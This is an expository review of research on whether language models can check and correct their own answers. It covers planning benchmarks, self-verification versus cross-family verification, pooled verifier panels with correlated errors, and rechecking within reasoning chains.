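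In Blocksworld, telling GPT-4 the first error in its plan raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 unaided attempts. The content of the feedback therefore mattered in Blocksworld, although Stechly and colleagues concluded that it hardly mattered. GPT-4 could use an accurate critique of a plan even though it couldn't write one.

Repeated guessing also did nearly as well as Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method in which a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and searches among them. GPT-4 with a sound verifier solved 70% of Game of 24 problems with up to 150 plain attempts per problem, at no higher cost, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts on the same problems.

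### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Ordinary questions gave similar results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews its answer and tries again with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on GSM8K, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA.

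A little algebra shows why good models have so much to lose. Let a be the accuracy before correction, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d.

At 95.5% accuracy, correcting every wrong answer would add 4.5 percentage points, but changing 4.7% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. GPT-4 must have changed at least 6.8% of its right answers to wrong ones.

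Huang and colleagues traced several of the gains reported in earlier self-correction studies to the design of the experiments. Some studies had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, which sets d to zero. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a program that tried two of the other four at random after each wrong answer would correct half the mistakes and reach 87.9%.

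Another study had left some of the instructions for a writing task out of the first prompt and put them in the correction prompt. With those prompts, correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt included all the instructions, the first draft scored 81.8 and correction lowered the score to 75.1.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a later benchmark covering common sense, mathematics and code, found however that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, though some of these methods use outside feedback or extra training.

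### Following a plan move by move

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded directly to the planning results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They ran a similar loop for up to ten rounds with models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 85.5% with self-critique. Taking a majority vote over five critiques in each round raised this to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound validator. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, and a sound validator did no better.

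Their critique prompt made the model simulate the plan. For each move, it had to find the conditions the move required, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The researchers removed parts of the prompt in turn on 1,000 larger problems, where first attempts solved about 56%. The full prompt, without worked examples, raised the share solved to 79.5%. Removing the domain rules lowered it to 74.4%, and also removing the three steps for checking each move lowered this to 64.0%. A prompt that only asked for a chain of thought about the plan reached 57.5%, almost no improvement.

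This fits GPT-4's failure to benefit from step-by-step checks in Blocksworld. Reasoning in words isn't enough if the model doesn't keep track of where the blocks are. The results are hard to compare directly, though, because Bohnet and colleagues used different models and gave them 16 worked examples of planning. GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2%, a smaller improvement than Gemini's, and Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld at all. The mistakes were also different, since Gemini's critiques almost never rejected a correct plan and most of the remaining errors were wrong plans it had accepted.

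Newer models validate plans reliably but still struggle with questions that have no short checking procedure. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on eight planning tasks. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93.1% of the questions on whether a plan was valid, 56.9% of those on which facts could ever become true, and 6.9% of those on which actions could ever become possible. To validate a plan, the model follows one sequence of moves, but to show that something can never happen, it has to rule out every sequence.

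Longer reasoning and larger models helped much less with these questions. Qwen's score on reachable facts rose to 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete list of reachable states, but fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the puzzle incorrectly.

*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) describes reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, that still invent edges in a graph and then wrongly conclude that it can't be coloured.

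### Checking only the most prominent condition

When GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, one of its answers was 6 / (1/4). This equals 24 but uses just one of the two 1s. A verifier that checked only the total would accept it.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, looked for this shortcut in models that judge scientific claims against clinical trial reports, tables and charts. A claim should pass only if the evidence supports every condition in it. The usual tests can't show whether a model checks every condition, because their false claims have an error in the most prominent one, such as a changed number. For each kind of evidence, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote about 200 false claims in which the most prominent condition was true and the error was elsewhere, often in how two facts were related.

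All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones, on all three kinds of evidence. The drop was largest for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where it rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims and 60.6% of these claims. It accepted 75.6% of true claims, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 6.0 to 1.9. For GPT-5.4, the ratio on charts fell from 7.5 to 4.5.

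Telling Gemini to list every condition and check each one made it reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones. The prompt made the model stricter without making it better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

A model that tried to check everything but was worse at combining facts would also show the drop that Liu and colleagues take as proof that models stop at the most prominent condition. One of their experiments suggests this alternative, because giving the models the relevant facts separately didn't consistently help, while explaining how those facts fit together did.

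There is less evidence that the same thing happens when models check their own work. The paper's only test of this used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, on its own answers to science and competition mathematics questions. In only about a quarter of its rejections, the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual error. Telling it to check every condition raised that share by two to three percentage points.

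### Pairing a model with a sound verifier

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed *LLM-Modulo* as an alternative to self-critique. A language model suggests plans, and a set of outside critics tests each one and reports any faults to the model. The model can also translate plans into the format the critics need and help experts write down the rules of the domain. Any plan that passes sound critics is valid under those rules, even if the model is unreliable. But the system can only find solutions that the model suggests, and somebody has to build the critics.

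This recommendation has held up better than the claim behind it, that language models can't plan or check plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names, which is hard to explain as approximate retrieval.

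Retrieval may have played a part, because the model recognised four of the eight types of puzzle from their structure alone. But in the other four, renaming made it fail only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved. So complexity theory is relevant when a model can carry out the short checking procedure, as Gemini did for Blocksworld plans and GPT-4 did for arithmetic once it wrote out the steps.

Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, because a model that usually plans well can still get a particular plan wrong. Where a sound verifier exists, it is more reliable than the model's own checks, and any self-critique method should have to beat repeated guessing checked by that verifier. Without one, a developer has to rely on the model's own checks, and later systems train models specifically to write useful critiques.

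A sound verifier's guarantee also applies only to the input it receives. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), models translated plain-language plans into a form that a program could check. The program's verdicts were about 96% accurate with GPT-5 as the translator and about 52% with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan, so the program had correctly verified a plan that differed from the original.

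## Thirty-seven models checking their own and each other's answers

When no sound verifier exists, a developer can still choose which model checks the answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested whether it is better for a model to check its own answers or for another model to check them. They had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions and judge answers.

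The researchers grouped the models into families, each a series of related models in different sizes. They compared self-verification with same-family verification, in which a model judges answers from other models in its family, and cross-family verification, in which it judges answers from models in other families. Most of the results come from 21 post-trained models in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, but when a Qwen2.5 model judges one of them, the pair still counts as cross-family.

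The nine benchmarks cover logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, grade-school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science and two areas of general knowledge. Generators and verifiers both wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### Resampling until the verifier accepts

Lu and colleagues rated each pairing by its verifier gain, which they derive from a simple procedure. The generator answers a question again and again until the verifier accepts. Let a be the generator's accuracy, t the verifier's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability at, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − a)f, or rejects the answer with probability r = 1 − at − (1 − a)f. The procedure succeeds if the first acceptance, after any number of rejections, is of a correct answer:

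P(correct) = at × (1 + r + r² + …) = at / (1 − r) = at / [at + (1 − a)f].

This is the share of accepted answers that are correct, or the verifier's *precision*. Verifier gain is precision minus a, which simplifies to

gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / [at + (1 − a)f].

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and small if the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

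Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when it verifies its own answers, accepts 95% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.34) = 0.626, a gain of 2.6 points over the original 60%. A verifier from another model family accepts 85% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Its precision is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.14) = 0.785, a gain of 18.5 points, although it rejects more correct answers.

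If the procedure stops after n attempts and keeps the last answer, the improvement is gain × (1 − r^(n−1)), where r is the share of answers the verifier rejects. The stricter verifier has r = 0.35, so three attempts give 16 of the 18.5 points, but a verifier that rejected 90% of answers would achieve only a fifth of its gain in three attempts. Lu and colleagues ran the procedure on all 144 pairings of 12 small models. As the formula implies, verifier gain tracked the real improvement more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with three.

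The derivation also assumes that a, t and f are the same for every question. When they vary, verifier gain can be far from the improvement that resampling would give. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier accepts 90% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are right. Of the answers it accepts, 82% are correct, compared with 50% overall, so its verifier gain is 32 points. But resampling would not improve accuracy, because on any one question the accepted answers are no more likely to be correct than the rejected ones. The gap that Song and colleagues defined would correctly be zero. Verifier gain is therefore safer for ranking pairs of models than for predicting how much a pair will improve.

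It is still a better guide than the verifier's own accuracy. If a generator is right 90% of the time and a verifier accepts 98% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the verifier is right 89% of the time but gains only 0.7 points. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is right 70% of the time but gains 20 points.

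### Self-checks gained least

Self-verification produced the smallest gains, checks by other models in the same family produced slightly larger ones, and checks by models from other families produced the largest. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers. They accepted wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family more often than weaker models did, but were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

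Some of this pattern would appear even if models had no bias towards their own work. A verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 gains 25 points when the generator is right half the time, but only 6 points when it is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself always checks a strong generator, while its cross-family average includes many weak ones. The smaller room for improvement doesn't explain the rise in false acceptances, but the difficulty of the errors might, since Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch.

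To separate bias from difficulty, researchers need every verifier to judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. After this adjustment, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would then accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

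This looks more like making the same mistake twice than like favouritism. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79% of cases. Solving the problem again is therefore a weak check on such questions.

Jin and colleagues got better results by making the check narrower. The model answers again, and if the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy of the model, which sees the image but neither candidate answer, answers that question, and the original answer stands only if the recorded detail supports it. This cut false acceptances by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. However, a preliminary version withdrew 12.1% of the correct acceptances along with 23.9% of the wrong ones.

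### Verifiers accept what they might have written

Lu and colleagues suspected that how similar two models are matters more than whether they belong to the same family. They converted the solutions of 12 models into vectors that represent their meaning, and scored each pair of models by how closely their solutions to the same problems matched. The more alike two models were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Across families, the verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a trend.

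They repeated the analysis using the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. Most models assign higher probabilities to Llama's short, conventional solutions than to DeepSeek's long ones, which makes raw probabilities misleading, so they subtracted each generator's average. False acceptances again rose with similarity, and the gain across families again fell.

The models' accuracy could produce these correlations. Two strong models write similar solutions partly because both are usually right, and their mistakes tend to be on hard questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate or when they share a developer or architecture.

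### Reasoning training, and checks made while solving

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions, whose training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Post-training raised average accuracy at solving problems by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families better at checking other families' answers. But the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification.

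Part of that fall follows from the generator's higher accuracy alone. If training raised a generator's accuracy from 40% to 75% and left the verifier's true positive rate at 0.9 and its false positive rate at 0.3, the gain would drop from 27 points to 15. Higher accuracy does not explain the increase in false acceptances. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason already check their work while solving, so a separate check has little left to find.

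This would explain several of the results. If a model has already looked for mistakes, the errors in its final answer are the ones its check missed, and the same check will probably miss them again. Errors made by a model from another family haven't been through that check, so the model can still catch them.

For evidence, the researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Accidental matches, such as a word problem about waiting for a bus, can't explain the difference, because all four families answered the same questions. The count shows that the newer models write differently.

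The count doesn't establish that the models check anything. The search counts a single "wait" as much as ten careful recalculations, and it doesn't show whether a check followed, whether it covered the right step or whether it changed the answer. The next section covers what such rechecks do. The search also misses unannounced checks, such as substituting a solution back into an equation, so the older models may check more than the count suggests.

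Even if the newer models check their work as they go, that might not be why self-verification helps them so little. There are only four families, and the two that use these phrases also solve more problems and were trained differently. A more direct test would compare the 73% of DeepSeek's solutions that contain such a phrase with the 27% that don't, on questions of equal difficulty. If checking along the way is the reason, a separate check should help more on the 27%.

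### Does the gap grow or shrink with scale?

Song and colleagues found that larger models had a larger relative gap when they checked themselves, while Lu and colleagues found no such advantage for stronger models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Song and colleagues tested older base models. The relative gap, which allows for how few errors a strong model leaves, grew with size in their study, but the absolute gains, which are closer to verifier gain, did not grow steadily. In Lu and colleagues' newer study, the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families gained something from self-verification, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing.

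A larger model may therefore be a better judge in general and still gain less from judging itself.

### Mathematics gains more than recall

In all three pairings, gains were higher for grade-school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for common sense, science and general knowledge. This agrees with the earlier comparison of Sudoku and trivia.

Lu and colleagues also appeal to complexity theory, since Sudoku and the logic puzzles belong to classes of problem that are thought to be hard to solve but are quick to check. The test puzzles were too small for this to matter much. Solving one of the logic puzzles (3SAT) means finding true-or-false values that satisfy between two and eight conditions. A random guess meets each condition seven times out of eight, so guessing would solve about half of the puzzles. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells. The gains more likely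 come from the check being simple and different from the solving, because the model only has to go through the conditions one at a time.

Matrix multiplication gained less, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. However, Freivalds' algorithm is such a shortcut. It multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, which is far quicker for large matrices. It would save little work on the four-by-four matrices in this test, though, and a model would have to use it unprompted.

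### Weaver, a weighted panel of weak verifiers

If one other model is a better check than the generator itself, many others might be better still. Weaver is the method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed for pooling 33 reward models and language-model judges with hardly any marked answers. It converts each verifier's score into a verdict s, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and combines the m verdicts with Bayes' rule:

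P(correct | s₁, …, s_m) = P(correct) × P(s₁ | correct) × … × P(s_m | correct) / P(s₁, …, s_m).

This is the odds update from the first section, applied once for each verifier. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If A rejects an answer that B and C accept, a majority vote would keep it. The formula multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 for A and by 0.6/0.5 for each of the others. The resulting probability that the answer is correct is about 15%.

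The difficulty is finding each verifier's true and false positive rates, t and f, without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver estimates the overall share of correct answers, p, from about 1% of the questions, and then uses two kinds of equation:

P(i accepts) = p × t_i + (1 − p) × f_i

P(i and j both accept) = p × t_i × t_j + (1 − p) × f_i × f_j.

Weaver can count the left-hand sides directly from the verdicts. With 33 verifiers there are 66 unknown rates and 561 equations, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit them best. In effect, a verifier gets a high weight if it agrees with the others the way accurate verifiers would. This only works if most verifiers are better than chance, because verifiers that are consistently wrong can agree with each other just as well as accurate ones.

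Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The average accuracy over MATH500, GPQA and two sets of MMLU questions was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Any of the 100 answers correct | 91.9% |

With Llama, the self-verification method that Zhao and colleagues had used with Gemini did worse than taking the first answer. Weaver did slightly better than a single answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7%. Removing the verifiers that accepted or rejected almost everything raised Weaver's score on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7%.

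Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%.

### When the panel shares its errors

Both the formula and the pairwise equations assume that verifiers make their errors independently, given whether the answer is correct. Suppose instead that C in the example above is a copy of B, so that both accept the same 55% of answers. Two verifiers this weak, with independent errors, would both accept only 30.5%, so the equations can fit the higher agreement only with rates that make B and C very accurate. The closest fit gives them a true positive rate of nearly 100% and a false positive rate of 10% or less. Verifier A often disagrees with them, so it looks almost worthless, with a true positive rate of about 60% and a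 false positive rate of about 50%. When A rejects an answer that B and C accept, the formula now puts the probability that the answer is correct at about 99%, although the true probability is 13%.

Weaver's results show that its panel of verifiers provided plenty of independent information. But the gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers. They attribute this to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

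Several papers from 2026 measure how much judges' errors overlap. They use a formula from survey statistics. If n judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. However many judges are added, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Some of the judges'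 errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The overlap is greater among stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
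|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Some of the overlap among the best judges may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. In the table, the mixed panel has the most independent information, but three accurate judges with overlapping errors still scored higher. On a set of safety questions, where the commercial models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

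These findings complicate the advice to use a verifier from another family, because among today's leading models, a different developer is weak evidence of different mistakes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that commercial models were almost equally correlated whether they came from the same provider or different ones, but a commercial model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Lu and colleagues' models varied greatly in size and ability, which may be why changing family helped so much.

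Researchers disagree about whether better statistics can solve this. Kohli tried one method that estimates judges' reliability from their agreement, much as Weaver does, and another that weights judges by their known accuracy. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and on the main set of questions the agreement method did worse than a simple vote. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two developers with Weaver, drops the assumption that judges are independent. It models their scores as a mixture of an answer's true quality and shared influences, such as a bias toward long answers, and reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

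CARE must still identify which common influence is quality, and by default it picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation in the scores. If a preference for long answers affected the scores more than quality did, CARE would reward length, and researchers would need some human-rated answers to detect the mistake.

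## Rechecking inside a single chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often check their work before anyone asks them to. Partway through a solution they write something like "wait, let me check" and go back over an earlier step. About a fifth of the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on a sample of SAT mathematics questions were checks, by the count of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. Three invented solutions to the theatre question show what such a passage can do. It can correct a mistake:

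> 40 × 37 is 1480 and 3 × 37 is 101, so 1581. Wait, let me check 3 × 37. That's 111, so 1591.

It can confirm the answer with a test that the answer might have failed:

> ...so 1591. Wait, let me check. 1591 divided by 37 is exactly 43. Good, 1591.

Or it can make the solution longer without testing anything:

> ...so 1591. Wait, let me make sure. There are 43 rows of 37 seats and I need the total. Yes, 1591.

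Researchers call a recheck *corrective* if it replaces a wrong result with a right one, and *confirmatory* if the result stays the same. The division and the restatement would both count as confirmatory, although only the division could have exposed a mistake. Adding 1480 and 101 again and getting 1581 would also count as confirmatory.

### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 attempts at competition mathematics from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used another language model to mark every line that stated an answer, and counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of these marks.

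More than 90% of the reflections ended with the answer they had started from. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over five benchmarks, the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, and 29% of its reasoning came after the first answer.

These counts are weak evidence that rechecking is wasteful, because a good check would also mostly confirm earlier results. Suppose 90 of 100 results are right, and a check fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils none of the right ones. Only 5% of the checks correct anything, yet accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Better evidence of waste is that the models reflect more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per attempt on MATH500 but only 3.7 times on the much harder AIME 2025.

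### On the way to an answer

Kang and colleagues' comparison of first and final answers leaves out the mistakes a model fixes before it states its first answer, and there may be many of these. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at whole solutions by four models on four mathematics benchmarks. They split each solution at its line breaks and had GPT-5 pick out the steps in which the model explicitly evaluated its own reasoning. GPT-5 then used the context to label each of these steps a *rethink*, which changes the approach, or a *recheck*, which tests an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these steps were rechecks.

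Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them and found 54 corrections among 482 rechecks (11%). The confirmatory group is mixed, because GPT-5 was told to include rechecks that missed a real error or introduced a new one. In a separate pool of 10,000 rechecks, mostly from older competition problems, about 30% were corrective, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

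*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to these mid-solution checks. It used Gemini models to break 1,260 solutions into small steps and label how the steps were connected. Reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per solution and final answers about 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Many of the corrected steps were already right, but the corrections helped on balance.

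Correcting a step doesn't always correct the final answer, though. Only 14.4% of the wrong steps contributed to a wrong final answer; the rest didn't, mostly because the model had abandoned the line of reasoning they belonged to.

### Suppressing the rechecks

Long and colleagues also tried stopping the rechecks. A small classifier detected when a sentence was about to start a recheck, and a program inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." In one version, the program did this every time. In a selective version, it first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the pool of 10,000 and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary.

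Over five benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, no suppression | Accuracy, all suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Length, all suppressed | Length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | −11.0% | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Full suppression reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which would be unlikely if rechecks did nothing. Selective suppression had no clear effect on accuracy, which rose in six combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The paper's headline saving of 20.3% comes from full suppression on MATH500, where selective suppression saved 16.8%.

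The inserted sentence removes a check and also tells the model that the result is fine. Its wording matters too, since models often started checking again after the milder "No need to check".

### Do corrections matter more on hard problems?

A defender of rechecking could say that averages hide its value, because a rare correction is worth most where mistakes are common. Kang and colleagues' figures can test this. Averaged over their eight models, accuracy was:

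| Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Share of first-answer errors recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Reflection recovered 42% of the errors on the easiest set and hardly any on the AIME, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern the defender needs. Some of the MATH500 gain may be an artefact of marking, because many of the answers in that set are expressions, and a marking program can reject a correct expression that the model hasn't yet put into its final form. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer and had it write that answer up, it scored 94.4% on MATH500, although only 92.2% of its first answers had been marked correct.

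The same cut lowered scores by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.8 on AIME 2025. These drops support the defender less than their size suggests, because Qwen3-8B's reflections had added only 0.4 and 2.9 points on those exams. The program that detected first answers probably stopped some attempts too early.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompted reflection on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On hard questions, reflection usually helped unless all the model's candidate answers were already right. On easy questions, it helped only when most of the candidates were wrong. These results give the defence some support, though a model that reflects when prompted may behave differently from one that does so unprompted.

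*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that on the AIME, wrong solutions contain more words like "wait" and accuracy falls as their number rises. Hard problems could cause both the rechecking and the errors, so simply comparing solutions with many rechecks to solutions with few can't show whether rechecking affects accuracy.

### Training on reflections improves the first answer

Rechecks might also be useful as training material, even if they rarely change an answer when the model writes them. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through sixth statements of the answer. They trained Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version, with the same total amount of text. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those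 trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflections for only 0.3.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

The models also did not learn to correct themselves from examples of correction. When the researchers varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%, Llama's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5% and 6%, with no trend.

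Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. Alternatively, the model may learn to check its steps before it commits to an answer. Rechecking would then help in a way that comparing first and final answers can't detect. But the models trained on more reflections took about as many tokens to reach a first answer as the others, which counts against this explanation because extra checking should have taken more.

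### Estimates without a written check

A recheck could reveal information without being its source. The model's internal state might already indicate that 1581 is wrong, and "wait" might only put this into words. The wording is still informative, since Lee and colleagues found that steps were right 78.1% of the time when the model commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it sounded unsure and 45.6% when it was negative.

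Even before reasoning models existed, researchers knew that a language model can estimate whether it is right without writing any reasoning. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers with a label check like the one Song and colleagues later used, and called the probability of the label "true" P(True). Without examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was a poor guide. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, it became reasonably *calibrated*, meaning that answers rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Showing the model five of its own attempts helped further, at least on questions with short answers.

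They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone, before there is any answer to check. They measured these estimates with the AUC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. After training on trivia, the AUC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task of completing passages. The estimate may partly reflect how hard the question is for anyone.

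### Reading correctness from hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a similar signal inside six reasoning models. They split each solution at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and marked the answer in each part as right or wrong. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the hidden state at the end of each part whether the answer was right, much as Gekhman and colleagues did with factual answers. The simplest probes turned a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability.

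Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an AUC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic questions. The probes transferred well between sets of mathematics problems but badly to logic, where a probe trained on grade-school problems scored 0.56. A probe on a Llama model without reasoning training did much worse.

The probe also showed that the reasoning model continued for longer than it needed to. Stopping once the probe's confidence passed 0.85 cut token use on MATH by 24%, with accuracy at 88.2% compared with 88.6% for full solutions. Raising the threshold to 0.9 still cut token use by 19% and left accuracy unchanged.

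The experiment doesn't establish that the rechecks gave the model no new information, because the researchers read the hidden state at the end of each part. If the part was a recheck, the model had already written the division by 37 by that point, and its hidden state could reflect the result.

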